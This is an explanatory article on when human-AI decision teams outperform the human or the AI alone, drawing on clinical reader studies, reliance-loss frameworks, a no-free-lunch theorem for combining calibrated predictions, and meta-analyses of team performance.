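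Human correction is useful in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. For human correction to work, people must find real exceptions like this more often than they imagine them.

Their first theorem concerns teams that never change an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Such a team passes the strict test if and only if both kinds of correction hold. This follows from the identities, because p(001) and p(110) are then zero and only the first brackets remain. A second theorem covers teams in which people may abandon shared answers, provided they are right to do so at least as often as they are wrong. Both corrections together are then still sufficient but no longer necessary, since gains on shared answers could make up for a correction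 that fails. The fourth theorem drops these conditions and is equivalent to requiring both identities to be above zero.

If the person and the AI differ in accuracy, the team only needs to be compared with the more accurate one. When that is the AI, a team that beats it also beats the person. Then, as long as the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, human correction is necessary and sufficient for the strict test, and algorithmic correction follows from it. When the person is more accurate, the two conditions swap roles. A hospital whose software outperforms its doctors therefore only needs to find out whether the doctors are right more often than not when they overrule it.

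Campagner and colleagues also ask whether appropriate reliance guarantees a pass. For this question, they call reliance appropriate if, when the person's first answer differs from the AI's, the person accepts more than half of the right suggestions and refuses more than half of the wrong ones. Both of Schemmer's scores, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, must therefore be above one half. This doesn't guarantee a pass, because the person above who ended up at 78% scores 0.6 on both and still falls short of the AI.

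Their third theorem lists eight side conditions, any one of which closes the gap as long as people don't lose by changing answers they share with the AI. One is that people wrongly accept and wrongly refuse suggestions equally often. Under this condition, p(100) and p(010) are interchangeable, and the two halves of the definition become the two kinds of correction.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on data from seven studies of clinicians. The table gives the accuracies calculated from their pattern counts, with leads in percentage points.

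| Study | Answers | H | A | T | T − A | T − H | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | −3.0 | +1.0 | fail |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 840 | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | −3.6 | +7.1 | fail |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 5,149 | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | −5.6 | +4.9 | fail |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 4,480 | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | −0.5 | +2.6 | fail |
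| Endoscopy, colitis | 4,336 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | +4.3 | +1.6 | pass |
| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | +10.4 | +9.4 | pass |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | +7.3 | +3.4 | pass |

The totals don't always match the numbers of participants and cases in the paper. For the X-rays, it mentions 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, which would give 84 answers. *Five Degrees of Separation*, an earlier report by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues on the same group's experiments, has 16 orthopaedists and 18 images, which gives exactly 288. The percentages here use the counts themselves.

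All seven teams beat the unaided clinicians. The three that passed the strict test were the three whose unaided clinicians were better than the AI. The other four failed both tests, though the inflammatory-lesion team missed the lenient one by only 21 answers, a gap that may be due to chance.

Five of the seven AIs were simulated, so researchers determined when the suggestions were wrong. Only the X-ray and colorectal studies used real AIs. A real AI's mistakes may have a pattern that clinicians can learn to recognise, but simulated mistakes have none if they fall on arbitrary cases. Both studies with real AIs passed, but the clinicians were also ahead in both, so the seven studies can't separate the two explanations.

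In the MRI study, radiologists held out against the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They also abandoned a right answer that the AI shared 11 times, and got from a shared wrong answer to the right one only once. So:

- T − A: (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46 answers, or −3.0 points
- T − H: (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = +15 answers, or +1.0 point

The condition for algorithmic correction held, since people who gave way to the AI were right to do so 46 times and wrong 21 times. The condition for human correction failed, and it was the one that mattered because the AI was more accurate than the people.

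For the colorectal lesions the results are:

- T − A: (954 − 251) + (245 − 173) = +775 answers, or +7.3 points
- T − H: (827 − 540) + (245 − 173) = +359 answers, or +3.4 points

Both corrections held comfortably here. Among the three teams that passed, only the X-ray clinicians had a net loss from changing answers that matched the AI's. That net loss was 6 answers, which hardly mattered because their good corrections outnumbered their bad ones by 36 in one comparison and 33 in the other.

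### How far to trust the colorectal result

The colorectal counts come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). The endoscopists first diagnosed 504 video clips without the AI's opinion. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same clips again with its opinion on the screen. The second answer was therefore a new diagnosis, not a reconsideration of a "first answer" they had just given. Some of the 245 improvements and 173 losses on shared answers may come only from looking at a clip again on another day.

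The AI's 72.9% accuracy also depends on how the endoscopists read its output, which changed from frame to frame. They had to report what they took the AI's diagnosis to be, and in about one case in seven they called it uncertain or hadn't noticed a diagnosis. The 72.9% figure counts all of these cases as errors, and they make up roughly half of the AI's recorded mistakes. Some of the 954 cases counted as endoscopists resisting a wrong suggestion must therefore be cases where they saw no definite suggestion.

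When an algorithm interpreted the same output, and uncertain results again counted as errors, the AI scored 79.3%. The team's 80.2% would still pass the strict test, but it would beat the AI by about one point instead of seven. Excluding the uncertain cases raises the AI's score to 84.9%, but that score covers fewer clips than the team's, so comparing the two would be unfair to the endoscopists.

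There is better evidence that the endoscopists could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than that they did much better than the AI. Reverberi and colleagues found that the AI's opinion multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong. Whether the endoscopists accepted its opinion depended partly on how confident it seemed, which they judged from cues such as whether its diagnosis stayed the same throughout the clip. The AI was right 67% of the time when they rated its confidence very low and 91% when they rated it very high. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its diagnosis in 28% of the cases where they rated its confidence very low and 89% of those where they rated it very high. They also switched less often when they had been very confident in their own diagnosis.

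The fixed-rate formula gives a rough estimate of how much this discrimination helped. Endoscopists deferred to the AI on about 53% of the disagreements in which one side was right. If they had deferred at random at that rate, they would have lost about 2 points compared with working alone, because the AI was, by this count, weaker than they were. Instead, they gained 3.4 points. In the bleeding study, clinicians deferred on about 30% of such disagreements. Deferring at random at that rate would have gained them 3.1 points, because their AI was much better than they were, and they actually gained 4.9.

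### The "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap". In their account, a strong AI discourages people from stepping in, so its mistakes go uncorrected. They warn that users may come to rely on it too much.

Human correction failed in all four studies. It can fail because people catch too few of the AI's mistakes or because they reject too many of its right answers, and the pattern counts point to the second, which is under-reliance. When clinicians started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its suggestion between 59% (heart traces) and 84% (knee MRI) of the time.

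If the clinicians had never given up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, the inflammatory-lesion team would have beaten its AI, but the MRI, ECG and bleeding teams would still have done worse than theirs. The MRI radiologists would have been right to keep their own answer 223 times instead of 202, which is still fewer than the 238 times they were wrong to keep it.

A strong AI makes the strict test harder for an arithmetical reason. The AI's lead in accuracy, A − H, equals p(01) − p(10), so the larger the lead, the larger the share of disagreements in which the person is wrong. People who treat every disagreement alike will then override the AI wrongly more often than correctly, even if their attitude to it hasn't changed.

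The right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing people down, for instance by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But they also report that all seven studies already had clinicians diagnose first without the AI. If the problem is that people cling to their first answer, asking for one could make it worse.

The earlier report has some evidence for this. Radiologists were 84% accurate on the half of the MRI cases where they saw the suggestion from the start, and 77% accurate on the half where they answered first. Among the ECG readers, the group that saw the suggestion from the start was 82% accurate, and the group that answered first was 66% accurate. The simulated AIs were set to be 80% and 70% accurate, respectively, so in both tasks the clinicians who saw the suggestion from the start were more accurate than their AI. The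 comparison isn't clean, because the two MRI conditions used different cases and the two ECG conditions used different people. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these clinicians deferred too much.

### Better reliance scores, worse result

The reliance scores can be misleading on their own, as two of the endoscopy studies show. Clinicians in the bleeding study scored higher on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance than those in the colitis study. Yet the bleeding team finished 5.6 points below its AI, while the colitis team beat both the AI and the unaided clinicians.

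| | Bleeding | Colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right at first | 1,025 | 519 |
| Clinician accepted its answer | 376 (37%) | 174 (34%) |
| Only the clinician right at first | 485 | 635 |
| Clinician kept their answer | 410 (85%) | 494 (78%) |
| Held out correctly minus wrongly | 410 − 649 = −239 | 494 − 345 = +149 |
| Gains minus losses on shared answers | 4 − 53 = −49 | 52 − 15 = +37 |
| Team minus AI | −288 | +186 |
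| Team minus clinician alone | +252 | +70 |

Each score is a proportion within one kind of disagreement and doesn't measure how common that kind is. In the bleeding study, the AI was right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. Clinicians refused 63% of its useful corrections and so missed 649 correct answers, while keeping 85% of their own right answers preserved only 410. In the colitis study, the clinician was right more often than the AI, so clinicians missed fewer correct answers by refusing 66% of the useful corrections (345) than they preserved by keeping 78% of their own right answers (494).

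Both groups were reluctant to change their minds. This was reasonable for the colitis group, who were better than their AI, but it hurt the bleeding group, who were ten points worse than theirs. To match the AI, the bleeding group had to refuse wrong suggestions about 2.1 times as readily as right ones, before counting their losses on shared answers, but they managed only 1.3 times. The colitis group needed a ratio of only 0.8 to match their AI, which they would have reached by refusing suggestions at random.

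Swapping the two groups' rates confirms that the difference lies in the disagreements. With the colitis group's rates, the bleeding clinicians would have finished about 6.9 points below their AI instead of 5.6. With the bleeding group's rates, the colitis clinicians would have beaten their own unaided accuracy by about 3.0 points instead of 1.6.

Much of the colitis result also came from cases where the clinician and the AI had both been right or both been wrong. These cases account for 37 of the 70 answers by which the team beat the unaided clinicians. Without those 37 answers, the lead would have been 0.8 points. The team rejected most of the AI's useful corrections, so by Campagner's definition it didn't rely on the AI appropriately, but it still passed the strict test.

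### Asking a second clinician

If people are poor judges of their own disagreements with an AI, somebody else could settle them. Cabitza and colleagues simulated this with recorded answers from their MRI, ECG, X-ray and endoscopy experiments. A clinician diagnoses the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees, the diagnosis stands. If not, a second clinician, who has seen neither answer, makes the final diagnosis. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote of three.

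For knee MRI, the simulated accuracy was 87%, compared with 76% for the radiologists alone and 80% for the AI. The vote overrules the AI only when both radiologists disagree with it. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 58% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and both are wrong on only about 6% of those it gets right. Per hundred cases, the vote makes 11.6 good overrides and 4.6 bad ones, a net gain of 7 correct answers, which accounts for the rise from 80% to 87%.

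With weaker clinicians, the vote is less accurate than the AI alone. Cabitza and colleagues put the ECG readers' unaided accuracy at 54% and the AI's at 70%. Two such readers will often agree on a wrong answer, and the vote's simulated accuracy was 63%. In the endoscopy data, the vote reached 85%, below the 89% the formula predicted, probably because some cases are hard for everyone, so the clinicians' errors were not independent.

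The two tests were designed for a team of one person and an AI, whereas a vote of three adds a second clinician. The MRI version would need a second reading for about a third of cases. But no one has to judge whether the AI is right, since the second clinician only has to diagnose the patient.

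## How much room is there to beat the better agent?

If a person can only choose between their own answer and the AI's, the final answer can be right only when at least one of the two is right. The team's accuracy can't exceed the share of cases where this is true. How far this limit is above the better agent's accuracy depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

### The ceiling

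Suppose H is 60% and A is 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of cases, so the ceiling is 96%. If the person is right only when the AI is also right, both are wrong on the 10% of cases the AI gets wrong, so the ceiling is 90%. No way of choosing between their answers could then pass the strict test, and the best policy would be to accept every suggestion.

For cases in between, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* gives the formula:

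share both wrong = e(H) × e(A) + ρ × √[e(H) × (1 − e(H)) × e(A) × (1 − e(A))]

e(H) and e(A) are the person's and the AI's error rates, 40% and 10%, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The square root is 0.147, so every 0.1 of correlation lowers the ceiling by about 1.5 points. A correlation of 0.41 lowers it to 90%.

The pattern counts from the bleeding and colitis studies give the ceilings for two real teams.

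| | Bleeding | Colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Better single agent | 83.5% (AI) | 82.6% (clinicians) |
| Ceiling | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Ceiling if errors were independent | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| Team | 77.9% | 84.2% |

Clinicians and AI made some of the same errors, but both teams could still have beaten their better agent by around ten points. The colitis team beat its better agent by 1.6 points out of a possible 12, and the bleeding team did worse than its AI.

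Teams rarely get near the ceiling, because that takes the right choice in every disagreement. In the 60/90 example with independent errors, only the AI is right in 36 of every 100 cases, and only the person is right in 6. To gain those six points, the person has to overrule the AI in exactly those 6 of the 42 disagreements. If they correctly overrule it in 3 of the 6 but wrongly overrule it in 3 of the other 36, the team is no more accurate than the AI alone.

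Some of the room below the ceiling may be unusable. If a coin toss replaced the person on yes-or-no questions, it would be right on half of the AI's mistakes, so pairing it with the 90% accurate AI would give a ceiling of 95%. But nothing about a toss shows whether it is right, so the best anyone can do is ignore the coin and score 90%. People's lucky guesses also raise the ceiling without helping the team reach it.

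### What a rational chooser could achieve

Guo and colleagues build their framework around a more realistic limit, which allows for what the person could know when choosing. A human and an AI each recommend an answer, and a decision-maker sees the case and chooses between the two recommendations. The human recommender and the decision-maker can be the same person. Reliance is the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when the recommendations differ.

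The rational baseline is the better agent's score, so a team that reaches it passes the lenient test. The rational benchmark is the expected score of someone who always picks the recommendation more likely to be right, given all the information available in each case. Guo and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "value of rational complementation". It is the most a team can expect to gain over the better agent by choosing between recommendations.

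Take again the person who is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI that is right on 80. Both are right on 60, and in 30 disagreements one of them is right. Suppose the cases are scans, some clear and some blurred, and the disagreements divide like this:

| | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 18 | 2 | AI |
| Blurred scans | 2 | 8 | person |

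A rational decision-maker follows the AI on clear scans and the person on blurred ones, and gets 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 right. The baseline is 80, so the value of rational complementation is six points. The ceiling is 90, but no one can reliably gain the last four points because the exceptions look just like the other scans of their kind. If the AI had been the better choice on blurred scans too, the benchmark would have equaled the baseline of 80. Nobody could then have expected to pass the strict test by choosing between the AI and the person, even with the ceiling still at 90.

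According to Guo and colleagues, an AI's explanation cannot raise the benchmark because it adds no information beyond the case and the recommendation, which the rational decision-maker already uses perfectly. An explanation can still help real people, but only by helping them use that information better.

The benchmark is an upper bound on the expected score only for someone who picks one of the two answers and has no information beyond the case and the two recommendations, but Guo and colleagues treat it as a bound for any participant. A radiologist who remembers that her first answer was a guess has extra information, and she could in principle use it to beat the benchmark.

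### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too seldom, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these two kinds of error, Guo and colleagues calculate what a rational decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did. This decision-maker accepts the required number of suggestions, choosing those with the greatest expected advantage over the person's own answers.

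- Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this constrained score.
- Discrimination loss is the constrained score minus the person's actual score.

They divide both by the value of rational complementation, so a loss of 1 equals the whole gap between baseline and benchmark.

Two hypothetical radiologists, Dana and Eli, each face the 30 disagreements above. Dana follows the AI on 25 of them, accepting 18 of its 20 right answers and 7 of its 10 wrong ones. Eli follows it on 20, accepting 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

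| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where they follow the AI | 25 | 20 |
| Cases right (T) | 81 | 80 |
| Best possible at that rate | 83 | 86 |
| Reliance loss | 3 points (0.5) | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 2 points (0.33) | 6 points (1.0) |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI on 20 of the 30. By Guo's definition, Dana over-relies on the AI and Eli relies on it exactly the appropriate amount. Yet Dana narrowly passes the strict test, while Eli only matches the AI. Advice to trust the AI a little less might help Dana, but Eli needs a better way to tell which suggestions to refuse.

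Comparing scores as well as rates of reliance avoids mistaking a harmless difference in reliance for a problem. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance gives the same poor result, so someone far from the "right" level has lost nothing. The two losses are easier to measure separately than to reduce separately, and Guo and colleagues accept that an intervention aimed at one will probably affect the other.

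### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. They show the losses in graphs without giving figures, but they describe which was larger.

In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's fake-review experiment, which Bansal and colleagues re-examined, the AI was 87.0% accurate and unaided people were 51.1% accurate. Guo and colleagues compared five versions of the AI's help: its verdict by itself, or with example reviews, a heatmap of influential words, a random heatmap or a statement of the AI's accuracy. In every version, participants scored below the AI alone, which was the baseline. So did the rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as they did. Participants rejected so many suggestions that they would have scored below the AI even if they had chosen perfectly which ones to reject.

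A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 86% of the disagreements. Even a person who never accepted a wrong suggestion would then have to accept at least 73% of the disputed suggestions to match the AI's accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also found that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity because the people had little to add. When a team fails the strict test under these conditions, we learn little about whether people can use AI advice well.

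Two of the versions had similar reliance loss, but discrimination loss was smaller when participants saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw the heatmap. This seems odd, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and cannot show which suggestions are bad. Guo and colleagues think it taught participants something about how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth. Perhaps people who knew how accurate the AI was overruled it only when they felt very sure.

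The AI in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues was about as accurate as the participants, which left more room for teams to beat the better of the two. Guo and colleagues looked at the part of the experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test. Teams beat the baseline in all four conditions, with or without explanations, so they passed the strict test. But they gained only a small part of what the rational decision-maker would have.

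Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but the reliance loss was very small. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Like Eli, participants accepted roughly the right number of suggestions but often chose the wrong ones. Lowering people's general trust in the AI would therefore have achieved little. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

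Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the prediction from the start, so with equal scores, that group had done worse relative to its baseline. In their main analysis, people who answered first had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with another estimate and describe the reliance result the other way round, but still say that it confirms their main findings. It would be unwise to choose an interface on this evidence.

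Participants in that experiment gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability. Guo and colleagues scored both as 1 − (answer − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise, and concluded that people were better at giving probabilities. But someone who answers 50% for every defendant scores 0.75, while someone who guesses yes or no at random averages 0.5. At least part of the difference may therefore arise because probabilities let people hedge.

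### Estimating the benchmark from few cases

The framework assumes that people can form their own prediction on each case and consult the AI's recommendation before making the final decision. If someone copies the AI without thinking, or never looks at its recommendation, they aren't weighing two recommendations, and their measured reliance would be misleading. The framework also limits the decision-maker to two answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this works poorly for numerical estimates, because people can settle on a figure in between.

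Working out what a rational decision-maker would do is a harder problem. In the scan example, we knew how often each agent was right on blurred scans, but with real data the researcher has to estimate this. The benchmark then depends on how finely they sort the cases. It is 80 if they put all 30 disagreements in one group, 86 if they use two groups, and 90 if every scan is its own group.

Sorting cases more finely can produce patterns that are only chance. Suppose the AI has a two-in-three chance of being right in every disagreement, whatever the scan looks like, so nobody can do better than by always following it. A researcher sorts the 30 disagreements into ten groups of three and, in hindsight, picks whichever agent was right more often in each group. On average this gives about 23 right answers instead of 20, so the team seems to have more than three points of room, but all of that room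 is due to chance.

Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two estimates. The high estimate treats every distinct combination of case and recommendations as its own group. When each hotel review is unique and has one right answer, the imagined decision-maker knows that answer, so the estimate reaches the maximum possible score. For the low estimate, they use a clustering algorithm to group similar cases. They choose the number of groups by testing, on one part of the data, whether choices learned from another part still work.

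Their main graphs use the high estimate, so the room for improvement they show includes points that no real chooser could have won. They report that with the low estimate, the admission-test teams still had considerable room to improve and discrimination was still the main source of loss.

A benchmark can be well estimated and still be an unfair standard for participants. The rational decision-maker knows how the cases, recommendations and right answers are related, which participants may never have had a chance to learn. Hullman (2025), a co-author of the framework, examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. In the other 29, falling short of the benchmark could not show that participants had reasoned badly.

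### No free lunch for fixed rules

People often know much less than the rational decision-maker. They may have only a sense of how sure they are and a percentage from the AI. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that almost every fixed policy is unsafe, including the obvious one of following whoever is more confident.

Their theorem has three conditions:

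- The questions are yes-or-no, and the score is accuracy.
- Each agent gives a calibrated probability. Of the cases where it puts the chance of "yes" at 70%, for example, 70% really are "yes".
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a final answer, using no other information and no randomness.

They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are like. This is a much lower bar than the lenient test. The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain. (When the chosen agent says exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer.)

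A set of 20 cases, built with the method in their proof, shows how following the more confident agent can fail. The probabilities are for the answer "yes".

| Number of cases | Truth | Person | AI | More confident agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 1/3 | 7/9 | yes (wrong) |
| 1 | yes | 1/3 | 1 | yes (right) |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 7/9 | yes (right) |
| 2 | no | 7/9 | 1/3 | yes (wrong) |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1/3 | yes (right) |
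| 7 | yes | 7/9 | 1 | yes (right) |

Both agents are calibrated. For instance, the AI assigns a probability of 7/9 to "yes" on nine cases, and seven of them are "yes". Alone, the person and the AI each get 17 of the 20 cases right. Following the more confident agent gets only 16 right, and so does averaging the two probabilities.

The AI's 7/9 is accurate over all nine cases, but not for the two where the person says 1/3, because the answer is "no" both times. Calibration describes how often an agent is right at a given level of confidence, averaged over whatever the other agent thinks, so it can't be used to decide who is right when they disagree.

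The proof generalizes this. For any rule that sometimes overrules the person, Peng and colleagues take a pair of probabilities at which it does so and construct cases where the rule is wrong at that pair. They add other cases to keep both agents calibrated. On the resulting set, the rule does worse than the person and no better than the AI, as in the first ten cases in the table. They then do the same for a pair at which the rule overrules the AI, and mix the two sets. On the mixture, the rule does worse than both agents.

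A team that tries to pass the strict test can therefore fail the lenient one. Any fixed rule for when to depart from the better agent will make the team perform worse than both agents in some settings. Always following one agent avoids this, but passes the lenient test only if that agent is the better one. The theorem does not establish how common the bad settings are. A hospital might benefit from the more-confident rule for years, but it could not know this from calibration alone.

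### What escapes the theorem

One exception is when a calibrated agent is certain, meaning it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It is then always right, so following it is safe whatever the other agent predicts. In the 20 cases, a rule that follows the person unless the AI is certain gets 18 right and passes the strict test. Peng and colleagues compare this to tennis, where a machine may make the line calls while the umpire decides the rest. A probability of 95% is not enough. Software that displays "100%" but is occasionally wrong doesn't qualify either, because it isn't calibrated.

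A more general solution is to know how the two agents behave together. Someone who had learned from past cases that the answer is "no" whenever one agent predicts 1/3 and the other 7/9 would get all 20 right. Guo's rational decision-maker has this kind of knowledge by definition. Peng and colleagues point to "learning to defer", in which developers train a system on records of both agents' predictions and the outcomes to learn which cases to leave to the person. They argue that such data are necessary for any guarantee.

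Independent errors help too. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more accurate than any one of them. But no one can generally ensure that a person and an AI err independently, because they may have learned from the same textbooks or find the same scans difficult.

The other conditions also matter. Choosing between the agents by coin toss never does worse on average than the weaker agent, but it can't beat the better one. Accepting a fixed share of suggestions can't either. If the score is squared error instead of accuracy, averaging the agents' probabilities is reliable. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two possible answers.

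Unlike the theorem's fixed rules, real people can look at the case itself, which may give them more information than two probabilities do. But their confidence is often badly calibrated, and the theorem holds even for well-calibrated agents.

### A claimed threshold for winning

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* claims, in its main theorem, that a rule using two agents' answers and confidence can beat both agents if and only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate agents, that threshold roughly equals their accuracy. Two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, would probably gain nothing by combining their opinions.

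The mathematics doesn't support this claim. For two agents with the same accuracy a, the paper's formula for the threshold reduces to a² / (1 − a). This equals 0.5 at 50% accuracy, which matches the paper, but 3.2 at 80% accuracy, where the paper's value is 0.8. No correlation can exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 rules out nothing. A footnote restricts the formula to agents who do little better than chance, but the paper's illustrations use accuracies of 75% and 80%.

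Another formula is supposed to give the best possible team accuracy. For two people who flip coins independently, and whose confidence carries no information, it gives 75%, but no one could achieve more than 50% by choosing between their answers.

The claim of impossibility is also false in the paper's own model, where each agent receives a noisy reading of the truth and expresses it as confidence. Two equally accurate agents can always gain some accuracy by averaging their readings, unless their noise is identical, because averaging cancels some of the noise. For the two radiologists, the gain would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

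The paper's data are compatible with a small gain of this kind. Across 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, combining their answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2% for pairs below the claimed threshold and 0.3% for pairs above it. The 0.3% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pairs whose errors overlapped less gained more, as the ceiling implies, but this doesn't establish a level of correlation at which beating the better agent becomes impossible.

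## How often do human-AI teams pass each test?

In published experiments, the average human-AI team does better than people working alone but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. It therefore shows augmentation but fails both the lenient and the strict test.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

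### The average team

Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' g, because the experiments measured performance in different ways. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores and corrected for small samples. A positive g means the team did better than whatever it is compared with. If a task's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean the team scored 2.3 points lower on average. Many experiments tested several versions of the AI's help, so the 106 experiments gave 370 of these comparisons, or "effect sizes".

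Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The studies were almost entirely different from those in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
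| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Team against better single agent | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes for the better-agent comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two better-agent results are compatible, since their confidence intervals overlap widely. Without eight outlying experiments, the newer figure is −0.20. So there is no good evidence that teams have got worse since 2023, but they still don't pass the tests.

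The last row of the table shows that only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis measured the AI alone, so the other 88% can test only for augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways.

AI agents did most of the work for the newer analysis, searching for papers, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked further samples. That agent found no wrong figures in 30 papers, but it agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. These checks were small, but the result deserves more trust because it matches the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

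Both analyses found signs that published studies may exaggerate teams' gains over unaided people. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, as one would expect if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Neither analysis found clear signs of exaggeration when teams were compared with the better of human and AI.

Although the average is below zero, some teams beat the better agent comfortably and others fell far short of it. Nearly all the variation between results (98% in the first analysis and 94% in the second) reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so it is more useful to ask what the successful teams had in common.

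### When the AI is the stronger partner

A team's result depends a lot on whether the human or the AI is better at the task alone. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat the better agent by 0.46 when the human was better and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. In the seven clinical studies, too, teams passed only where clinicians were better than their AI.

This is partly because teams with a stronger human only had to show augmentation, which is common. When the AI was stronger, its advice helped people even more, with a gain of 0.74 over working alone, but the team also had to beat the AI. These figures don't show that people got worse at using advice.

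Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Their example comes from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

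The hotel-review team failed both tests by four points, and the bird team passed both by nine. People would get the hotel result by accepting 78% of disputed suggestions at random, since 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 is about 69. The hotel participants may have had some ability to pick out bad suggestions, but the three averages can be explained without it.

Accepting suggestions at random can't explain the bird result, because it never beats the better agent. If the errors of people and AI were independent, perfect choices between their answers would have given 95%, so the team gained nine of a possible 14 points. This fits the idea that people who are better at a task are also better at using advice on it. But the comparison covers only one pair of tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis.

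### Matching the AI to the people

Bansal and colleagues had already tried to remove the AI's advantage in accuracy. They measured how well people did alone in pilot studies, then chose test questions on which the AI would do about equally well. The three tasks were deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice questions from the law-school admission test. The AI scored 84% on each set of 50 reviews and 65% on the 20 law-school questions. In the pilot studies, people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on law-school admission questions.

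The study recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. People judging reviews could earn a bonus by scoring over 90%, but not by simply copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

Teams passed the strict test on all three tasks, with every kind of help. On the beer reviews, unaided people averaged 82% in the main study, and people who saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence averaged 89%. In relative terms, people with the same help were 20.1% more accurate than unaided people on the law-school questions, but only 2.2% more accurate on the book reviews. Few of the book reviews were hard for people and easy for the AI, so the AI had few mistakes to correct.

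The test was as easy as it can be without making the AI the weaker partner. When the two are equally accurate, the team passes if the person rejects wrong suggestions even slightly more often than right ones. The experiment is good evidence that people can tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some degree, but it doesn't show whether they can do so well enough to beat a much stronger AI. Even with this easy test, the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that teams on the law-school questions gained only a small part of the improvement available.

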